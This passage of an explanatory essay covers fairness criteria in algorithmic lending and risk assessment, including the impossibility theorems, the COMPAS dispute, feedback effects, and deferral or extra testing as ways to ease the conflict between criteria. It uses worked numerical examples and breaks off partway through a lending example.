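# Fairness over a sequence of decisions: when criteria that conflict in a single classification can be met together

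## What the fairness criteria are and why they conflict in a single decision

To make decisions about people, banks predict which applicants will repay a loan and courts predict which defendants will commit another crime. Both are sometimes wrong. A group fairness criterion requires some rate that describes the decision rule to be the same in every group, such as men and women or Black and white defendants. The rate might be the share of applicants the rule accepts, or the share it rejects among applicants who would have repaid.

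In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers proposed several fairness criteria for educational and employment tests and found that the criteria could not all hold at once, as Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*. The problem returned with machine learning, and most work since then has studied a single decision about a fixed population. A smaller group of researchers argues that the conflict eases or disappears when decisions are made in sequence. Judging that claim requires knowing which criteria conflict and under which conditions.

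### One loan decision, two groups

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The trait it wants to predict is *qualification*, written Y: Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, Y = 0 for one who would not. The bank cannot see Y. It sees income, credit history and so on, and on that evidence it accepts (D = 1) or rejects (D = 0). Its decisions turn out like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
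|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted (true positives) | 35 | 21 |
| Unqualified, accepted (false positives) | 15 | 9 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negatives) | 15 | 9 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives) | 35 | 61 |

The *base rate* of a group, written p, is the share of its members who are qualified. It is 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B.

*Demographic parity* holds when the bank accepts each group at the same rate. With G for group:

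P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The bank accepts 50% of A and 30% of B, so it fails statistical parity. An auditor can check this without knowing who was qualified, which explains much of the criterion's popularity. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) cites the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' framework for assessing discrimination, which requires an equivalent check when organisations use profiling to pick people for closer investigation. But a careless rule can pass the check. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen hires do worse, and their group acquires a bad track record.

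*Separation*, also called equalized odds, requires that the chance of getting the loan not depend on group among people who would repay, nor among people who would not.

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1 this is the true positive rate (TPR), which equals one minus the false negative rate (FNR). For y = 0 it is the false positive rate (FPR). The bank's TPR is 0.7 in both groups (35 of 50 in A and 21 of 30 in B). Its FPR is 0.30 in A (15 of 50) and 0.13 in B (9 of 70). So the bank meets the separation condition for y = 1 but not for y = 0.

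*Sufficiency*, also called predictive parity, requires that the chance a person is qualified, given the bank's decision, be the same in each group.

P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = B), for d = 0 and d = 1

Among accepted applicants, the chance of being qualified is the positive predictive value (PPV), which is 0.7 in both groups. Among rejected applicants, the chance is 0.30 in A and 0.13 in B. The bank therefore meets half of this criterion too, the half that some authors call "predictive parity". When the rule gives a score instead of a yes or no, sufficiency means that people with the same score have the same chance of being qualified in both groups. If that chance also equals the score, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified, the score is *calibrated*.

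Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, associates sufficiency with a judge, who wants to know how far to trust a prediction once it is made, and separation with a defendant, who wants to know how likely an innocent person is to get an unfavorable prediction.

### The COMPAS dispute

This difference of viewpoint started the modern debate. COMPAS is software from the company Northpointe that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Its report, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, found that among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants but 23% of white defendants had received a medium- or high-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants had received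 a low-risk label. The "positive" label is the harmful one here, unlike in lending, so a false positive is a person wrongly treated as dangerous. Northpointe replied that the labels meant about the same thing for both groups, and ProPublica's own tables support this, since 63% of the Black defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended, against 59% of the white ones. A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted the predictive values, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica had based its accusation.

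### Why the numbers cannot agree

Both sides' calculations were roughly correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed how this was possible, using an identity that takes a few lines to derive.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It has pN qualified members, and the rule accepts a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives. It has (1 − p)N unqualified members, of whom the rule accepts a share FPR, so there are (1 − p)N × FPR false positives. PPV is the share of true positives among everyone accepted, which means that the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting the two counts into that ratio gives

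(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This equation follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for any group and any rule with at least one true positive, whether a computer or a loan officer applies the rule. In the bank's case the second factor is 0.3/0.7 and the third is 0.7 in both groups. The first factor, the odds of being qualified, is 1 in A and 3/7 in B. FPR is therefore 0.30 in A and 0.13 in B, and the bank could not have made these two equal while keeping the other two rates as they were. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a label with equal predictive value had to produce unequal false positive rates or unequal false negative rates.

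If the bank instead insists on separation, it brings group B to the same rates as A, a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3. It then accepts 21 qualified and 21 unqualified applicants from B, so half of its loans to B go bad, against 30% of its loans to A. If it insists on sufficiency for rejected applicants as well as accepted ones, one way is to accept 60 people from A, 42 of them qualified, and 20 from B, 14 of them qualified. In both groups, 70% of accepted applicants and 20% of rejected ones are then qualified. But a qualified applicant has an 84% chance of a loan in A and a 47% chance in B.

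In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general result for scores, the one people usually mean by "the impossibility theorem". Their three conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that qualified people get the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too. All three can hold only if the data allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates.

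The proof is short. Let x be the average score of unqualified people and y the average score of qualified people. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p

The other two conditions make x and y the same in both groups, which leaves two equations in two unknowns for the bank's applicants. Group A, with p = 0.5, gives x = 1 − y, and group B, with p = 0.3, gives x = (3/7)(1 − y). Both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means the score never errs. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. One of them gives every applicant the same score, p.

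When base rates are equal, a decision rule can meet the criteria together, but a particular rule may still fail to. For example, a bank could assess applicants from one group less carefully than those from the other.

Allowing small violations of the three conditions does little to avoid the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the conditions nearly hold, the data must be close to allowing perfect prediction or close to having equal base rates, and the closer the conditions come to holding exactly, the closer the data must be. The conflict also extends beyond yes-or-no decisions. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves that separation and sufficiency cannot both hold for any number of categories, provided that some decision has a positive chance of reaching people of every true type and occurs in a group whose mix of types is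 unusual.

### Do any two criteria conflict?

Writers often compress all this into the claim that, when base rates differ, no two of demographic parity, separation and sufficiency can hold together. That is nearly right. A group's acceptance rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If separation holds, TPR and FPR are common to both groups, and setting the two acceptance rates equal leaves

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR) = 0

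The two ways to satisfy this are equal base rates and TPR = FPR, which means the rule accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery does.

Bargh and colleagues describe a hypothetical mortgage lender with 6,000 older applicants, a third of whom repay, and 2,000 younger ones, a tenth of whom repay. If the lender passes 30% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in each group, demographic parity and separation both hold, but its decisions don't distinguish repayers from non-repayers. If its predictions improve so that it passes 70% of repayers and still 30% of non-repayers in each group, separation still holds, but demographic parity fails because the lender passes 43% of older applicants and 34% of younger ones. It can restore demographic parity at 30% while still passing 70% of repayers, but only by passing 10% of older non-repayers and 26% of younger ones, which violates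 separation.

Smola and Smola set out the exception for each pair when base rates differ:

| Pair of criteria | Both can hold only if |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and separation | the decision or score carries no information about qualification |
| Separation and sufficiency | prediction is perfect |
| Demographic parity and sufficiency | never |

The last row follows from averaging. Under sufficiency, people who receive the same decision are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. If both groups also receive each decision at the same rate, their average chances of being qualified, which are their base rates, must be equal.

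The first row is easy to overlook. Kleinberg and colleagues omit it in a side remark on demographic parity, and *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) omits it from its statement of the theorem, which gives perfect prediction and equal base rates as the only exceptions. Although no bank wants to lend by lottery, the omission matters to anyone reading a claim that a scheme meets several criteria at once, because making decisions less informative is an easy way to meet them.

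Miconi adds a fourth criterion, that the ratio of people flagged to people who reoffend be equal across groups. COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to 58.8% of Black defendants, and 51.4% of Black defendants reoffended. For white defendants, the figures were 34.8% and 39.3%. Equalizing this ratio conflicts with separation and with sufficiency whenever base rates differ, unless the predictor is perfect or trivial. Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify a rule as fair, because some further criterion fails whenever the groups' data differ in any way. Their theorem, unlike the older ones, applies even when base rates are equal.

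### If the base rate moved

The bank's false positive rates differed between the groups only because the odds p/(1 − p) differed. If PPV and TPR stay at 0.7 in group B while its base rate rises, the identity gives an FPR of 0.20 at p = 0.4 and 0.30 at p = 0.5, the same as in A. At p = 0.5, B's column in the table becomes 35, 15, 15, 35, identical to A's, so demographic parity, separation and sufficiency all hold.

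The false positive rates become equal because B's rises from 0.13 to 0.30 while A's stays the same. The bank makes 15 bad loans to B instead of 9, but also 35 good ones instead of 21. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that PPV and TPR stay at 0.7. If more people in B became able to repay, their incomes and credit histories would probably change too, so the same rule would generally have different error rates.

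The groups' actual base rates also have to change, because equalizing them only in the data is not enough. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the groups' base rates matched. The usual measures then showed parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% using data from audit studies, which test employers directly.

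### What "one-shot" takes for granted

Everything so far concerns a *one-shot decision*, defined by three assumptions: there is a single classification, the population is fixed, and we judge the decision by its immediate results.

The first is that the population, including p, is given. Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about how the features, groups and true outcomes arose, so their theorem covers any process that produces such data. But it has no bearing on whether p will be the same next year.

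One-shot analysis also assumes that each applicant gets a single, final decision D. Real procedures often have more steps. The mortgage lender that Bargh and colleagues describe uses its prediction only to choose which applications to investigate properly. A false positive at that stage takes up an investigator's time, while a false negative ends the application of someone who would have repaid.

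The third assumption is that nobody responds to the prediction. *Classification* explains that, with a fixed distribution over features and outcomes, the prediction cannot influence the outcome. The chapter's counterexample is a school that predicts which students will drop out and uses the predictions to help them, so that fewer drop out and some of the predictions turn out to be false.

To fill in its table, the bank must also know how many of the people it rejected were qualified. A real lender learns about repayment only from people to whom it lent money, so it could not fill in the half of the table for rejected applicants. Researchers call this gap in the record *selective labels*.

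### Feedback, and two kinds of sequence

*Feedback* is the effect of present decisions on the people and data that later decisions face. The idea long predates machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces it through twentieth-century social scientists such as Merton, Morgenstern and Simon, who asked whether anyone could predict social events if predictions change what people do. In machine learning it is usually called *performative prediction*, a term from 2020 work by Perdomo and colleagues. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes it as a cycle in which a deployed model's predictions influence the environment, the environment produces new data, and developers retrain the model on those data.

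Predictions can affect outcomes through individuals or through whole markets. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow, a property company whose estimates of house prices affect what houses sell for. The cycle of predictions and outcomes may settle into *performative stability*, which *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes as a fixed point where predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that come from acting on them. This fixed point need not be a good one. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions affect the data, and also that these predictions are often undesirable. For example, if a bank expects a group to default and therefore offers it only ruinous terms, those terms may well cause the defaults it predicted.

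Because people respond to the bank's decision rule f, each fairness criterion can be applied either to P, the population before the bank announces f, or to P(f), the population after people have responded. Economists call these the *ex ante* and *ex post* populations. The bank can satisfy separation on P and violate it on P(f), or the reverse. Somerstep and colleagues illustrate the difference with a firm that hires on the basis of an imperfect skills assessment. Workers decide how much to invest in their skills based on the firm's hiring rule and the cost of training. The workforce changes slowly, as new workers enter the labour market and old ones retire, so P(f) describes the workforce that results in the long run.

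"A sequence of decisions" can therefore mean two different things. In one, the decision-maker adds stages for the same people, such as a second test or *deferral*, which leaves an unclear case undecided and sends it to another reviewer. People's qualifications don't change, so the base rates remain 0.5 and 0.3, but the bank learns more about each person. In the other, the decision-maker repeats its decisions on a population that changes in between, perhaps because the rule gives people a reason to become qualified. The base rates can then change too.

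The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. Extra stages bring a decision closer to the first, and repeated decisions can bring groups closer to the second or move them further from it. Chouldechova's identity still holds for the final outcomes of any chain of tests and in every round of a repeated process, because it follows from counting people. A sequence can only change the numbers that go into it. Both effects can occur in the same case. When an applicant whom the bank turned down comes back two years later with a steadier income and a longer credit history, the bank has more information, and the applicant's chance of repaying may also have changed.

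## The case for choosing between the criteria now

The bank must accept or reject its 200 applicants now, when 50% of group A and 30% of group B would repay. Those two rates may one day be equal, but the bank cannot use that possibility to decide whom to accept this week. An applicant it wrongly rejects is no better off if the criteria become compatible in ten years. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial cannot wait for the criteria to become compatible either. Many researchers conclude that decision-makers have to choose which criterion to break.

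Manish Raghavan, who proved the theorem about calibration and average scores with two others, surveys the responses to it in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (2024) and argues that no technical innovation removes the need to choose. Some legislators have tried to make the choice by law. A bill proposed in Idaho in 2019 would have required courts' pretrial risk assessment tools to have equal error rates across groups (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*). The bill failed. If it had passed, a "high risk" label would generally have meant a different chance of reoffending in groups with different base rates.

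### Giving one criterion priority

The usual argument for sufficiency is that a prediction is meant to inform whoever decides. If a risk score of 15% means a 17% risk for white defendants and a 13% risk for Black defendants, it misinforms the judge. Most specialists in risk assessment take this position, according to Raghavan. Some researchers add that a judge who wants more equal outcomes should pursue them openly when deciding how to use the scores.

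Another argument is that error rates are a poor measure of fairness. Suppose the bank can sort its applicants into strong ones, who have a 70% chance of repaying, and weak ones, who have a 20% chance. Group A has 60 strong applicants and 40 weak ones, while B has 20 and 80. If the bank lends to all the strong applicants and none of the weak ones, it treats people with the same prospects alike, and sufficiency holds. But this is the rule that gave qualified applicants an 84% chance of a loan in A and a 47% chance in B. The gap arises because 16 of B's 30 repayers are weak applicants, compared with 8 of A's 50. To raise B's figure to 84%, the bank would have to lend to 56 weak applicants from B, of whom about 45 would default. Error rates depend on people far from the cut-off as well as on the borderline cases that a small change in the rule would affect, a problem Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad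 Goel call *infra-marginality*.

The philosopher Brian Hedden goes furthest, arguing in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that calibration is the only one of the usual criteria that fairness requires. In his example, people are in rooms, each with a coin, and the algorithm has access to each coin's bias. Suppose half the coins in one room land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, while in a second room the figures are 60% and 40%. The base rate of heads is 50% in both rooms. An algorithm that scores each person by their coin's true chance of landing heads is calibrated and as accurate as possible. Yet people whose coins land heads have an average score of 0.82 in the first room and 0.52 in the second, so the algorithm violates separation even though it treats nobody unfairly.

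Critics reply that people are unlike coins because nobody knows the objective chance that a particular defendant will reoffend, as Nielsen and Stewart (2024) point out in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. This matters because a bank whose scores are less informative for one group may have collected worse data on that group, and the coin case rules that out by assumption.

The case for separation rests on the harm that mistakes do. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk label harms a person more than a low-risk one, unequal error rates do more harm to the disadvantaged group. Raghavan reports Deborah Hellman's argument that calibration concerns what to believe about people, whereas fairness concerns how to treat them. Separation also has a practical benefit, because a lender that must keep error rates equal has a reason to collect better data on the group whose outcomes it predicts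 badly. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* tentatively defends adjusting predictions to equalize error rates in some cases where base rates differ, even if this worsens calibration.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues would not give priority to any of the criteria. They consider a college that wants its class to be both academically prepared and diverse. They prove that the common criteria almost always lead to a policy that is worse, for every preference of this kind, than some other policy the college could have adopted. Enforcing a criterion can make the class both less diverse and less prepared, and one criterion forces the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. They would instead have the college decide what outcomes it wants and design its policy to reach them. This avoids harming the people a criterion was supposed to protect, but the college has to state how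 much preparedness it would trade for diversity, and without a common standard, an auditor who disagrees has no agreed rate to check.

### Comparing similar people

In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, Beigang (2023) keeps both separation and sufficiency but modifies them with *matching*, a statistical method that pairs members of two groups who are alike in other respects. Beigang argues that the modified criteria no longer conflict.

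For example, suppose we match the bank's 20 strong applicants from B with 20 strong applicants from A, and its 40 weak applicants from A with 40 weak applicants from B. Each matched group has 60 people, of whom 22 would repay, so the base rates are equal. If the bank lends only to strong applicants, it accepts 14 of the 22 repayers and 6 of the 38 others in each group, and separation and sufficiency both hold. The matching leaves out 40 strong applicants from A and 40 weak ones from B, who account for the whole difference in base rates. Matched criteria can therefore establish that the bank treats similar applicants alike, but they cannot support a complaint that it rejects B's many repayers who look weak on paper.

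In one real dataset, matching eased the conflict but did not remove it. Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, paired Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data who had the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge. The sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates fell from 0.42 to 0.14, and the gap in predictive value fell from 0.05 to 0.03. Black defendants still had the higher false positive rate. The matched defendants were also unrepresentative, since 20% had more than one prior conviction, compared with 51% in the full data.

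Beigang's approach also leaves other conflicts unresolved. The same thesis proves that, under certain conditions, an algorithm whose prediction for a person would be the same if that person belonged to another group must violate both separation and predictive parity.

### Weakening one criterion

A decision-maker can also keep a criterion but loosen it. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, minimize a weighted total of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other. The tolerance makes a rule easier to find and can make it more accurate, and whoever sets the weights has to say how bad each kind of mistake is. But this method doesn't limit the gap in false positive rates, which ProPublica complained about.

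Another relaxation requires the score to be calibrated and the yes-or-no decisions based on it to have equal error rates. Claire Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar showed that both requirements can be met together. By Chouldechova's identity, though, the same decision still implies different chances of reoffending in different groups, and the scheme works only if the judge applies the cut-off mechanically.

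Philosophers have looked for a weaker substitute for calibration. Benjamin Eva proposed *base rate tracking*, which requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group. Calibration implies it, because calibration makes that difference zero. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that even this weaker condition conflicts with separation. As before, let x be the average score of unqualified people and y the average score of qualified people. The difference between the average score and the base rate is

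(1 − p)x + py − p = x − p(x + 1 − y)

Separation makes x and y the same in both groups, so base rate tracking holds only if

(p_A − p_B) × (x + 1 − y) = 0

Either the base rates are equal or x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If x = 0.3 and y = 0.7, for example, group A's average score is 0.5, which equals its base rate, but group B's is 0.42, which is 0.12 above its base rate of 0.3. Comparing ratios instead of differences gives the same result.

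Nielsen and Stewart weaken calibration differently. Their condition, *Spanning*, requires each group's base rate to fall within the range of that group's scores. For example, it forbids scoring every member of a group above 25% when 25% of the group reoffend. Unlike base rate tracking, Spanning can hold together with separation. In their simplest example, one group has one qualified member out of three and the other has two out of three. Every qualified person scores 2/3 and every unqualified person 1/3, so the average score for qualified people is the same in both groups, as is the average for unqualified people, and both base rates fall within the range of scores.

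This example does less to resolve the conflict than it seems, because its scores sort qualified from unqualified people without any mistakes. Nielsen and Stewart's yes-or-no example does contain mistakes, but a yes-or-no rule meets Spanning whenever it accepts at least one person and rejects at least one in each group, since every base rate lies between 0 and 1. For such rules, Spanning adds almost nothing to separation. If the bank's rule has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3 in both groups, it meets Spanning and separation, but its loans to B still go bad more often than its loans to A.

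Nielsen and Stewart do not offer Spanning as a sufficient test. Against the charge that it is easy to game, they argue that nobody using scores of 0 and 1 can guarantee both Spanning and separation without knowing who is qualified. But a lottery comes very close to meeting both in large groups.

### The largest sets that fit together

Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, asked how many requirements can hold at once. They took seven, each of which equalizes one figure across groups:

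- the acceptance rate
- the true positive rate
- the false positive rate
- the positive predictive value
- the share of qualified people among those rejected
- overall accuracy
- the ratio of false negatives to false positives

Separation and sufficiency each count as two requirements. Once a group's base rate is fixed, two more numbers determine its confusion table. Two groups therefore have four free numbers, and each independent requirement removes one. Defrance and De Bie found that when base rates differ, any two of the seven requirements can hold together, but only five of the 35 sets of three can, and no set of four can.

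The bank's original table is an example of one of those five sets. The groups share a true positive rate and a predictive value, and each group has as many false negatives as false positives. The false positive rates differ between the groups, which *Fairness Metrics* (2020) observes is a consequence of the first two requirements. Bringing both groups to a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3 meets a second set, separation with equal accuracy, because the bank then classifies 70% of applicants in each group correctly, but it no longer meets sufficiency. A third set combines demographic parity with separation, and only a lottery meets it.

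Criteria that can be met together can still be a bad choice. Defrance and De Bie considered requiring equal false positive rates and equal predictive value, since a false positive is the worst result for a defendant. They used base rates from the COMPAS data, 0.43 for white defendants and 0.54 for Black defendants. By Chouldechova's identity, the true positive rate for Black defendants must then be 64% of the rate for white defendants, so a tool that identified every white reoffender would miss 36% of Black reoffenders. They consider the resulting gap in accuracy undesirable, and they treat the choice among compatible sets of criteria as an ethical question that cannot be answered with performance figures.

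### When decisions help to produce the base rates

All these proposals take p as given. But a bank's refusals can keep people from building the credit history that would help them qualify later, so p may be partly a result of those refusals. Raghavan reports the objection that a calibrated predictor perpetuates past discrimination to the extent that discrimination shaped its data. A bank could satisfy sufficiency every year with scores that were accurate partly because of its earlier refusals.

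One answer is to define the criteria by what a decision does to the person. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that admission to a college affects whether an applicant graduates, so they distinguish the outcome if the college admits the applicant, Y(1), from the outcome if it does not, Y(0). In *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) use this idea to propose that a decision-maker should not discriminate among people whom the decision would affect in the same way. Applicants who would graduate only if admitted are one such group, and those who would graduate anyway are another. This approach accounts for the effect on the applicant being judged, although nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same person. It does not cover the effect on next year's applicants, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that a decision about one person has no effect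 on anyone else.

Feedback changes what is at stake in choosing between the criteria, but the bank still has to choose. Compared with lending only to strong applicants, separation at the rates of 0.7 and 0.3 gives group B seven more repaid loans (21 against 14) and 15 more defaults (21 against 6). If the bank cares about B's future base rate, separation is the better choice only when a repaid loan raises that rate by more than about twice as much as a default lowers it. To choose well this year, the bank needs an estimate of how its loans affect the people who receive them, as well as this year's table.

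## The case for adding decision stages for the same people

So far the bank has had to accept or reject every applicant at once, but most institutions can postpone some decisions. A bank can ask for more documents, a hospital can order another test, and a parole board can review a case that a risk tool leaves undecided. These steps don't change the base rates, but they give an institution more ways to arrange its decisions, and several groups of researchers have used them to try to avoid the conflict between separation and sufficiency.

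### Deferring some applicants

In the bank's original table, the groups have equal true positive rates and equal predictive values, but the false positive rate is 0.30 in group A and 0.13 in group B. Suppose the bank sets aside 40 of the 61 unqualified people in B it was going to reject, and decides on everyone else as before.

| | Group A | Group B, decided now | Group B, deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
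| Qualified, accepted | 35 | 21 | 0 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Qualified, rejected | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 35 | 21 | 40 (undecided) |

Among the applicants the bank now decides on, it accepts 70% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified in both groups. In both groups, 70% of those it accepts and 30% of those it rejects are qualified. Separation and sufficiency therefore both hold, even though the bank still makes mistakes.

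In exchange, 40% of group B waits and nobody in group A does. The bank still makes the same mistakes, accepting 9 unqualified people from B and rejecting 9 qualified ones. B's false positive rate rose to 0.30 only because 40 correct rejections dropped out of the calculation. If the next stage correctly rejects all 40, the original table and the gap return.

The bank also does not know which applicants are unqualified, so it has to use their scores to choose whom to defer. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, worked out how to do this with a score that is calibrated within each group. They call the share of a group that receives each score the group's *accuracy profile*. If two groups have the same profile, any rule that ignores group membership gives them the same predictive values and the same error rates. At each score, such as 0.7, the two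 groups have the same share of people, and the same percentage of those people are qualified (here 70%). The rule treats them all alike, so the groups' tables have the same proportions.

Without deferral, this fact is of little use. The average of a calibrated score is the group's base rate, so groups with equal profiles must have equal base rates. With deferral, the profiles need to match only among the people the bank decides on now. Let P_g(s) be the share of group g with score s, and let P\*(s) be the profile the bank wants both groups to have. The bank defers a person with score s with probability

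Q(s, g) = 1 − (1 − Δ) × P\*(s)/P_g(s)

where 1 − Δ is the smallest value of P_g(s)/P\*(s) at any score in the target profile. Δ is the share of the group that waits. Because the bank chooses at random among people with the same score, the people who remain at 0.7 still repay 70% of the time.

In the earlier example, group A has 60 strong and 40 weak applicants, and group B has 20 strong and 80 weak. To give B the same profile as A, the bank keeps all 20 of B's strong applicants and about 13 of its weak ones, so two thirds of B waits. If the bank then lends to the strong applicants, 84% of the qualified and 36% of the unqualified applicants it has kept get loans in each group. Alternatively, it can defer 40 strong applicants from A and 40 weak ones from B, which leaves 20 strong and 40 weak in each. 40% of each group then waits, but those who wait are strong applicants in A and weak applicants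 in B. Beigang's matching leaves out the same 80 people.

This kind of deferral works only if the score is calibrated within each group and every score in the target profile occurs in both groups. The further apart the two groups' scores are, the more people have to wait. Deferring 40 unqualified applicants also requires a score of exactly zero for all of them, because the score is calibrated and none of them would repay. The bank would then be postponing its decision on the applicants it was surest about.

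Canetti and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, the COMPAS scores of 5,278 Black and white defendants. To equalize all four rates, the tool had to defer about 36% of all decisions if it deferred only Black defendants, and about 25% if it deferred only white defendants, or 67% of that group. If it deferred both groups at the same rate, that rate was also about 25%. In all three versions, most of the deferred defendants had very high or very low scores. A simpler method defers the unclear cases, those with scores between two cut-offs. It postponed fewer than 20% of decisions, but it equalized only the predictive values and was much stricter with Black defendants.

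### The whole process is still one decision rule

The impossibility theorem still applies to the bank's final decisions, as Canetti and colleagues acknowledge, because an auditor can count them in a single table however many stages the bank uses. Even perfect later stages do not avoid the theorem. In the example with 40 deferrals, the next stage made no mistakes, but the gap still returned because the bank had already made mistakes on the people it decided on first. The theorem's exception requires the whole process to be free of error.

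Further stages can still reduce the conflict if they add information. Suppose the bank, which had been lending to all strong applicants, now defers 40 strong applicants from A and 40 weak ones from B, and gives those 80 people a second test that is always right. A qualified applicant's chance of a loan stays at 84% in A and rises from 47% to 73% in B. The false positive rate falls from 36% to 12% in A and stays at 9% in B. The old rule met sufficiency, but the new one does not, because 88% of the people accepted from A are qualified, compared with 79% of those accepted from B. If the second test gave no new information, the bank would go back to lending to the strong applicants, and all these rates would be the same as before.

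Whether deferral is fair also depends on how much harm waiting causes and how error rates count deferred people. Canetti and colleagues note that a deferral may keep a defendant in jail until another hearing, and that a delayed loan may be hardest on poorer applicants, including those very likely to repay. Their error rates exclude deferred people. If the bank instead counts deferring an unqualified applicant as a correct decision, which may be reasonable when the next reviewer is very accurate, B's false positive rate stays at 9 out of 70, so deferral doesn't close the gap.

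### Buying information where prediction is weaker

A bank that can run more tests could use them on the people whose outcomes it predicts badly. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach. In one version, the decision-maker sets how many facts it will collect about each member of each group. In the other, it collects facts about each person one at a time and stops when the estimated chance of being qualified is high enough or low enough, or when more facts no longer help.

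Kleinberg and colleagues' proof shows the limits of such budgets. Calibration fixes the ratio between a score's average error on qualified people and its average error on unqualified people, at 1 in group A and 7/3 in group B. More information shrinks both errors in proportion, so the ratio stays the same. If both errors are 0.3 in A, the bank can collect enough information about B to lower its error on qualified people to 0.3, but its error on unqualified people is then 0.13.

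Noriega-Campero and colleagues achieved calibration with one error rate equalized, or separation without calibration, but never calibration and separation together. They tested the method on four public datasets on poverty in Mexican households, American incomes, German credit and heart disease. Separation was possible in all but the income data, where no pair of error rates was achievable for both white and non-white people.

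The main comparison was with an older method that equalizes errors by randomizing some decisions for the group the model predicts better. That method wastes information the decision-maker already has, and it makes one group worse off without helping the other. With the same limited amount of information, the adaptive methods made fewer errors for both groups than randomization did. Individual budgets generally did better than group budgets. The comparison assumed that every fact costs the same to collect, and it ignored the burden on the people who supply the facts.

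Extra stages may also burden some groups more than others. *Efficient Candidate Screening Under Multiple Tests and Implications for Fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2020) studies job candidates whose test results are noisier in some groups than in others. An employer can equalize the groups' confusion tables by giving more tests to the noisier groups. But it cannot equalize them while giving everyone the same number of tests and applying the same rule to everyone. A candidate from a noisier group might reasonably object to taking five tests when others take two.

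Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, also want lenders to pay for more information, but they reject equal error rates as the goal because pursuing them can harm the groups they are meant to protect. Their lender tries to do the most good with a fixed budget, and can require that each group receive some minimum benefit. In their example, a lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. A loan costs $400 and a check on one applicant costs $50. A loan to any of the five applicants with good credit histories is worth $750 to society. The other eight have no history. A loan would be worth $1,000 for half of them and nothing for the other half, but the lender can't tell who is in which half without a check.

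With no checks, the lender expects only $500 from a loan to someone without a history, so it lends to the five applicants with good histories for a total of $3,750. If it checks all eight applicants without histories, it has money left for four loans. It expects to find four good applicants among them, for a total of $4,000. All the loans then go to people without histories, and the five with good histories get none.

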